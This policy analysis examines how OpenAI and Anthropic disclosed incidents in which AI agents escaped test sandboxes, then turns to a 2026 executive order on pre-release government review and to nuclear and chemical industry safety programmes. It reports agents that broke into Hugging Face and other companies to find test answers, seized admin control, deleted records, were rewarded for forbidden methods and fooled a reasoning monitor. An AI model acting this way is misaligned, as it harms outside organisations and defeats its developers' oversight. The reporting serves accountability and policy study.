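Hugging Face runs a website where developers store and share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents taking an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. They obtained internal credentials and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

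Hugging Face stopped the intruder without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. The company had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data.

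On 19 July, an alarm alerted OpenAI staff to unusual activity in the company's own network. They saw no connection with Hugging Face at first. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and they told Hugging Face the same day. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is true of the alarm on 19 July, but many readers would have thought it referred to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of its part in that attack a week after it ended, when Hugging Face had already contained it, disclosed it publicly and reported it.

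### Eight weeks of warning signs

OpenAI could have stepped in much earlier. Its technical report, published on 26 August, shows that around 26 May an internal team saw agents sending each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alarm led responders to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

On 5 July, after a system in the research network crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders shut the system down, rebuilt it with new restrictions and let the hacking tests resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages were.

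One disclosure in this period did go smoothly. The agents had found a flaw in another company's software, and OpenAI told the software's maker on 6 July, a day after responders discovered the compromise. Security engineers have reported software flaws to vendors for decades and know whom to contact, but they had no similar routine for reporting an agent that ignores its limits.

### A disclosure in instalments

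The details became public gradually. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, neither company had given the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, which it did not name. The same day, the technology chief of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed to Axios that an OpenAI agent had hacked one of his company's customers (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the victim's detailed account with OpenAI's short update.

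The August report was far more candid. It included evidence that OpenAI's training may have encouraged the behaviour, because some models had earned rewards after using methods they weren't supposed to use (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page review on the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates include the break-in but exclude the warning signs in May and June and the week in which OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack. The public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of the periods when staff could have raised the alarm.

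### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic started looking for similar incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By the next day it had found three among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models were in fact online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments.

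The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the search and began notifying the three affected organisations on 27 July. When it published its findings on 30 July, it had not yet reached one of them. The other two had not noticed the intrusions and might never have learned of them if Anthropic hadn't searched.

Anthropic later corrected this account. Its search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August, staff collecting material for METR found a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

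Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developer intends. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and had acted recklessly. It also reported that one model had deleted records in a real company's systems, which its July account did not mention.

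| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic, first three incidents | Anthropic, fourth incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | From April | January |
| Company learned of it | 20 July | 23–24 July | August |
| Told those affected | 20 July | 27 July, with one not yet reached by 30 July | By September |
| Told a government | Yes, but without a published date | Not stated | Not stated |
| Told the public | 21 July | 30 July | September |

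The row on governments has the least information. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agents' hacking only after someone had notified the FBI (Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026)). Anthropic's July account does not mention telling any government. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, asked Anthropic in August whether it had told any government body about such events. Anthropic did not answer that question, according to Casar's follow-up letter (2026).

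### What the law required

Three sets of rules deal with incidents like these, but New York's law does not take effect until January 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | A "critical safety incident" in one of four categories | Closely follows California's definition | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or major disruption of critical infrastructure |
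| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | The new AI office in the state's financial regulator | AI Office |

Three of California's categories require actual harm: tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from one of the catastrophic risks the law covers. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents did not come close to meeting any of these.

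The fourth category requires no injury and applies when a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out that behaviour are exempt. KQED reported that this exception covers the test OpenAI was running, but that is debatable, since OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. Even if the exception did not apply, the state would have had to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and not merely broken out. Anthropic's incidents fit the category even less well, because the company found no attempt by its models to hide what they had done.

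OpenAI and Anthropic therefore probably did not have to file a report with California. New York's law would probably not have required one either, even if it had been in force. UK AISI is a government body, not a developer, so California's reporting requirement would not apply to it.

The EU's code gives signers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, which can include a cyberattack. OpenAI disclosed its incident publicly a day after it made the connection, so it could easily have met that deadline. If Anthropic's five days began on 24 July, they ran out the day before it published. Neither company's public account gives a date for a report to the AI Office, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers internal testing. The office had no power to enforce these duties until 2 August.

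The companies' voluntary promises were even looser. In 2023 both had agreed to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities, with no deadline. The Frontier Model Forum's information exchange covers models that can act without human control, but its published terms do not require members to send warnings. Anthropic says it began its search in response to OpenAI's public disclosure and does not mention a private warning.

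### What changed afterwards

OpenAI blocked the hacking test and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the prototype. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. No reporting law required any of these steps, and they may well have cost OpenAI more than a fine under SB 53 would have.

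OpenAI is also rewriting its incident plan. The new plan will define severity levels that determine when staff must alert their superiors, and will name who can pause or end a test. These changes directly address what went wrong in May and June. But in the published outline, OpenAI promises to notify affected parties only "where appropriate", sets no deadline and does not mention governments.

Better monitoring should help too. The automatic review system from OpenAI's products flagged many of the dangerous actions when OpenAI ran it on some of the agents' activity. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from its incidents. But another new monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the case that worried Anthropic most. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true.

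Agreements with outside testers also changed. Anthropic's partners must now meet its requirements before they can run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The investigation is much wider than the review OpenAI commissioned. The main new promise among developers is in the Paris Call of November. Its signers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to share information on serious incidents but set no deadline.

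The US government's main response by early August was a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking skills before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finished it on time. Such tests may not cover a model like OpenAI's prototype, which the company never planned to release. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has called for a national law with mandatory safety standards and expects one in early 2027, when the new Congress convenes.

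On 21 August, without waiting for Congress, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The change would require developers to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The chief executive of Hugging Face had called for compulsory disclosure 18 days earlier. California's legislators had only days left in their session, and it was unclear whether they could act in time.

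OpenAI's definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face and probably Anthropic's incidents. It might not cover the late June incident, in which the agents took control of one of OpenAI's own systems, even though that was the best warning of what came next.

### Whether voluntary reports were enough

Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US law and policy at LawAI, said on 24 August that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting with the power to investigate serious cases, more insight into how companies use models internally, and a government able to respond.

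The Frontier Model Forum had warned in May, before any of these disclosures, that broad definitions and short deadlines lead to poor reports and that a duty to report can discourage sharing. It added that companies will interpret vague definitions differently, making their reports hard to compare.

The incidents mostly support Arnold. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed what their agents had done within a week of discovering it, sooner than California's deadline. But Anthropic looked only because of OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI made the connection after Hugging Face had gone public. If Hugging Face had repaired its systems quietly, the public might not have heard of any of these cases. In July, KQED pointed out that silence from other developers did not mean their models had never escaped.

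Voluntary disclosure also let OpenAI choose when to reveal the most awkward facts. In late July its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pressing for a quick release of the company's latest model. Officials may have known by then about the warning signs in May and June, but the public did not find out for another month.

The Forum's warning about haste also has some support, since Anthropic's first account left out an incident and gave an explanation that the company later withdrew. But waiting until September would have been worse, because the affected organisations needed to know in July. A reporting rule can allow for early mistakes. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), California asks for the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model and "a short and plain statement"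 of what happened. A company can provide all of that without knowing the cause. The EU code lets companies send a first report and add to it later.

Anthropic's larger search shows how a broad definition of a reportable incident could produce many irrelevant reports. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for possible internet access, and closer review found only the four incidents the company already knew about. Requiring companies to report every sign of unexpected internet access would be useless. If the duty covered unauthorised access to someone else's systems instead, these two companies would have filed perhaps a dozen reports, which a small office could read.

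The Forum is also right that legal risk can discourage openness. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it, other states sent it questions, and California later sued it. But this is a reason to require all companies to report serious incidents, because under a voluntary system only those that disclose them take the legal risk.

A duty to report would not guarantee that the public learns more. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, according to the bill text. If OpenAI had filed only the required short statement, outsiders would know far less than they do from its 38-page technical report. A good rule would therefore also require a public account once the affected organisations are safe.

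Shorter deadlines would not have helped much, because they usually start when a company discovers an incident. Anthropic could have reported its January incident in August and still been on time in California. OpenAI's staff saw the first signs in May, but those who could have acted did not understand them. A duty to monitor tests and keep a record of near misses that inspectors could read would have given both companies a better chance of stopping their agents before they reached anyone else's systems.

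## Executive Order 14409 and the releases of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, less than six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic had alarmed officials in April by announcing Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order created a voluntary process for companies to let the government examine such models before release, but the government acted before the details were worked out. By the end of June, it had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay the public launch of another.

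### Section 3, clause by clause

In section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design the review process. They had to consult White House advisers and the Commerce Department.

Under clause (a), the agencies create a classified process for measuring how good a model is at hacking and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model meets it, after consulting other officials. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

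Under clause (b), a developer can choose to ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies, and to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days under rules that protect the company's secrets. The developer can also choose to work with officials to pick "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. For example, a company might plan to release a model to trusted partners on 17 September and to the public on 1 October. If the government takes its full 30 days, its access starts on 18 August, more than six weeks before the public launch. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider the access period when they plan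 releases.

The company also has to find out whether its model qualifies, and the order sets no deadline for the NSA's answer. The policy group IAPS said the order left consequential questions open, including how officials would decide. The order doesn't specify what happens if the government finds a problem, either.

Under clause (c), section 3 does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company that thought officials had ignored clause (c) could not sue based on the order alone.

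### The signing that Trump called off

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the ceremony, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, phoned Trump that morning. He reportedly passed on a worry in the industry that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies and help China.

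Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead. One source said that Trump "just hates regulation".

The order he signed twelve days later was almost the same as the May draft. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable differences. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14, and it left the commerce secretary out of the consultation. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but Tech Policy Press noted that both versions explicitly ruled that out.

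The shorter window means the government has fewer models under review at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. If the government had kept each for 90 days, it would have had about six under review at any time, compared with about two at 30 days each.

Sacks got the shorter window, but it did little to address his concern about licensing. The government's first major intervention came ten days after the order was signed and relied on a different law.

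### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and several private groups spent a total of thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

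At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out, so outside lawyers had to analyse the order without seeing it.

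Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then found that every other model it tested on the same task could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model.

If that is right, foreign hackers could get elsewhere anything the directive denied them. But this account comes from the company whose product the government had just shut down. Officials may have had other evidence, but they published none, so outsiders cannot compare it with the company's account.

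Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the department that imposed the controls. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own testers thought that even the safeguards in place when it acted were strong.

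On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic also publicly promised the government that it would give designated agencies expanded early access to its models and their safeguards, assign staff to help the evaluators, report significant jailbreaks and provide computing power for government research. Much of this built on earlier cooperation and would probably have been useful anyway. The commitments were voluntary, but Anthropic made them on the day the controls ended, so it is hard to tell how freely it chose them.

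The episode also showed that section 3 does not settle how serious a weakness must be before officials act, when someone may find one even after agreed pre-release tests. Anthropic started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way of scoring jailbreaks. The draft scores jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use and how easily others could find them. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. A government that had agreed to such a scale could still have withdrawn the model, but it would have had to explain why a low score justified doing so.

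### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI had been discussing its next model, GPT-5.6, with the administration since before Anthropic's models went offline. On 24 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman about it. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The White House then asked for a limited release, and OpenAI agreed.

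The preview began on 26 June. OpenAI sent the government the names of customers it wanted to include, and the government gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against hackers. It said it had agreed because it thought the preview offered the best chance of a wider release within weeks.

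GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, was below the "Critical" level for hacking under OpenAI's published standard. In tests on the software behind two web browsers, it found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI said one reason for a phased release was that such tests can't capture every way people might use a model. The government had no published standard. Axios' source said officials had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, a comparison that other developers could not easily apply to their own models.

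CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration gave the company the go-ahead on 7 July. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
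|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| How | Binding export controls | A request |
| Immediate effect | Nobody could use it | Only customers whose names the government had seen could use it |
| What the company changed | A new classifier against one jailbreak | "Many changes", which Altman did not describe |
| Time until wide access | 19 days | 13 days |

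*Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) is the source of Altman's remark about changes. If the changes fixed real weaknesses, this is one of the few cases in which government testing improved a model before its public launch. Without details, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI fixed a security flaw or changed its marketing plan.

GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began two days after the launch. Section 3 covers who gets a model and when, so even a perfect review might not have affected the internal test that led to the attack.

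### A seven-page secret

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the agencies had finished the framework on time, but would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed companies on 4 August.

At that meeting, officials told the companies that they would not publish the framework. They also said they planned a public event to promote it, people familiar with the meeting told Semafor. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only participating companies would see the details. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that Nvidia, which supports open models, had staff in the meetings, but smaller and open-source developers were mostly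 absent.

On the day of the briefing, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its standards (Office of Sen. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In September, 28 organisations signed a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for less regulation. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some passages, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the framework's standards and structure. They also warned that showing the framework only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' position.

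The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and then sued to enforce the request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. The government's index of the records lists a seven-page Word document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*).

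The government withheld that document under three exemptions, which cover classified material, information that other laws keep secret, and privileged communications within government. The last exemption fits poorly because officials had already explained the rules to private companies, though they may not have handed over the document itself. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

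In the order, Trump required the benchmarking process to be classified but left the agencies free to publish the framework. There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to fail them, and a hostile government could learn which attacks worry American officials most.

### Who chooses the early users

Companies were already restricting access to their best hacking models before the order. In spring 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to people defending critical infrastructure, and its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme gave verified developers more of its models' hacking ability, according to Neowin. Anthropic had its own programme, Project Glasswing. Both companies consulted the government but ran the programmes themselves.

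That changed in June. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it said it would soon expand access through its own broader programme. Three weeks later, it was sharing the model only with American organisations, after the government approved this, and coordinating with officials on who should get access next.

| Model and date | How organisations got early access |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, spring | OpenAI's own vetting |
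| Mythos 5, 9 June | Project Glasswing, in collaboration with the government |
| Mythos 5, 26 June | A set of American organisations, after government approval |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | American organisations, with Anthropic and the government working to extend access |

The government may choose more fairly in one respect, because it has no reason to favour a company's best customers over a small water utility. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that should get help with access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

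But a place on the list is valuable. A bank that gets the model a month early can repair its systems before attackers have the same tool, while its competitor may not know that the list exists. Officials could also use early access to reward friends. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines them naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. There is no sign that this has happened, but the public text of the order would not prevent it. Its only criteria for choosing partners are the general aims of innovation and security.

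Mythos 5.1, the model at the centre of the dispute over British testing, came out a month after the agencies finished the framework. On 13 October, two days after news of the White House's reversal, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was still unresolved which models the framework covers, who can read it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

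### Is it a licence?

The administration says the process is voluntary, citing clause (c). That is formally correct for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI was not legally required to limit the preview, and the White House official said the company's meetings and tests with the government were also voluntary. But the official's description of the order as barring mandatory licensing goes further than the text. Clause (c) means only that section 3 does not authorize mandatory licensing.

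In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the export controls changed what "voluntary" meant. Two weeks before OpenAI received its own request, it had seen the government take a competitor's product off the market. In his view, no single step created a licensing system, but officials now decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it.

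The timing makes it likely that the export controls influenced OpenAI, but does not prove it. OpenAI had been working with officials before the controls, and it had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a large customer. The clearest test would be for a company to decline a request and launch anyway. OpenAI did not try this, and few companies would want to be the first to do so.

People who would disagree with Conner about most other regulation share his concern. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more burdensome than anything under Biden. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, said the country had been running an "informal" licensing system since Mythos, with no consistent rules.

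Ball does not object to early government access in itself. He and Kevin Frazier had proposed giving officials a period to "kick the tires" of new models, and Frazier and Rozenshtein compare section 3 to that idea. When Trump cancelled the May signing, they feared that access would continue through private channels, on terms that officials set case by case. Ball had called that alternative "opaque and essentially lawless". Trump then signed an order, but in June officials still settled the terms case by case.

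A licensing law would normally state what an applicant has to show, set a time limit for the decision and let the applicant appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI bore much of the burden of a licence without these protections.

Both companies have asked for clearer rules. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law, and on 30 June it called for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. Altman said that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". Anthropic's position is riskier than Altman's because it is asking for a law that could be used against it, although it had also just suffered from the lack of one.

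Others want government review to be compulsory. Days before the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the pro-Trump right urged the president to require testing of advanced models. After the June signing, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily", according to California Insider. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders welcomed Trump's recognition of the danger but said a voluntary order did almost nothing to protect people.

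A reckless company can stay out of a voluntary scheme. But if Congress made the current process compulsory without changing anything else, companies would have to pass a secret test, under secret rules, with no right of appeal. Conner's proposal tries to avoid this. He wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model. The law would also require disclosure, give companies access to the courts, and perhaps let Congress overrule the president's decision.

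### Outside assessors and published criteria

A narrower proposal would keep the order and change how officials apply it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch its mistakes.

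Liu suggests giving the assessment to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already do classified work and have the necessary staff and buildings. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

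These centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government, because Liu wants the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, to designate them. A laboratory that relies on the department for contracts might hesitate to tell the NSA that the agency had set the threshold badly. The centres would still provide a second set of experts, which the order does not require. But the extra step would take time, and a 30-day window leaves little.

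Her other, easier suggestion is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does, without revealing anything about the classified tests. A regional hospital network or power company could then see whether it qualified and apply.

### What a secret rule makes predictable

A company that has read the framework should know whom to contact, what the government will ask for and how officials will protect its secrets. It can set aside up to 30 days and have staff ready. After the GPT-5.6 launch, Altman expected OpenAI's next release to go "much smoother" because the company now understood the process. He said this three weeks before the agencies finished the framework, so OpenAI had learned by going through the process. The framework could give other companies some of the same knowledge.

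That makes the company's own preparations predictable, but the government's decisions are harder to foresee. The threshold for a covered model is based on a classified benchmark, so a developer may have to ask the NSA whether its model has crossed it. Passing a review may not rule out later government intervention either. The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but forced the model off the market three days after release.

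The British dispute came after officials had briefed the companies. If keeping new models from UK AISI was part of the framework, the administration changed its rules within about two months. If it was not, officials made an important demand that was outside the rules. Either way, a company that knew the seven-page framework in August could not have relied on it in October. The NSA's reported request that OpenAI and Anthropic pause their cryptography research, which became public in December, concerned work that section 3 does not cover.

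Secrecy also makes it easier for officials to depart from their own rules. Journalists, competitors and members of Congress can notice when a regulator ignores a published deadline. If the deadline is secret, the main witness is a company that needs the same officials' goodwill for its next model. The company has no rights to enforce under the order, and it might have to reveal confidential terms to complain in public.

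Companies that have not read the framework are worse off. Semafor reported concern in the industry that these companies might not opt in because they knew too little about it. For example, a start-up whose new model turns out to be very good at finding software flaws could ask the government for a review, but it might be accepting conditions it has never seen. If it launched without asking, it would risk a directive like the one Anthropic received, and a small company might not survive nineteen days without its main product.

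Developers of open-weight models can give trusted partners early access, but once they publish the weights, they cannot withdraw the model as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. The government therefore has an especially strong reason to see these models before release. Yet most of the developers who might build them were not present when officials explained how to take part.

Customers also need to plan, but businesses using Fable 5 on 12 June had no warning that it might become unavailable. A hospital or software company choosing a model today still cannot look up what would make the government withdraw it. The senators argued that clear standards would help national security by giving companies and customers more reason to build and use American models (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026).

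The administration could set a deadline for the NSA's decision, list the criteria for trusted partners, explain what happens when testers find a problem and name an official to hear appeals, all without revealing the benchmark. Developers would still not know the threshold, but they would know how long to wait for an answer and what to do if they disagreed.

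## Nuclear power and chemicals, two industry programmes with long records

AI companies' safety arrangements are at most a few years old, so there is little evidence yet on whether they prevent accidents. Two older industries set up safety programmes after disasters, and researchers have had decades to study the results. American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American chemical companies started Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. INPO sends inspectors to its members' plants, while Responsible Care relied mostly on members to assess themselves for its first 15 years.

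### How INPO works

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how nuclear companies realised after Three Mile Island that they were "hostages of each other". The public judged them as a group, so one careless company could ruin the rest.

INPO is a non-profit whose members include every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. It had 22 members in early 2025, according to the chapter it wrote for the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. INPO sets standards that often go beyond federal rules. A team that includes specialists from other companies' plants visits each site and compares its work with those standards. The company gets a written report and a numerical grade, and INPO later checks that managers have fixed the problems.

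Between visits, INPO collects data such as each plant's power output and number of events. Managers can use the data to compare their own reactors with each other and with the rest of the industry, as INPO's Jeff Place explained in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

INPO shares its inspection results and grades with companies' chief executives, who can act on them. The chief executives also sit on INPO's board and meet at a conference. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, put their involvement first among five reasons why INPO works, in slides from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford. If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive raises it with the company's chief executive and then with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

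Suspension from INPO would be expensive because the industry's mutual insurer sells policies only to INPO members. The insurer also sees INPO's reports, and a poor result can raise a company's premiums.

The NRC can go further and take away a plant's licence. If INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. In one case that Trout cites, INPO got a plant owner's two top executives fired by passing damaging information to the NRC.

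INPO did not have this authority from the start. Some members challenged it in its first five years, according to slides published by the think tank CSIS, and it became stronger only after a review by senior executives.

### A good record that is hard to explain

American plants now run reliably. INPO reports that the typical plant can supply more than 93% of its maximum output, and that workers' radiation doses and accident rates are near their lowest ever. But emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record years, and INPO says its goal of halving the number of serious events from the 2021 level is "proving to be challenging".

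The United States has had no reactor meltdown since 1979, but this is weak evidence that INPO reduced the risk, because such a record was likely with or without a reduction. American reactors have run for very roughly 4,500 reactor-years since then (about 100 reactors for 45 years). If the risk of a meltdown was 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year, the chance of having none in that time would be about 64%. If INPO had cut that risk in half, the chance would be about 80%.

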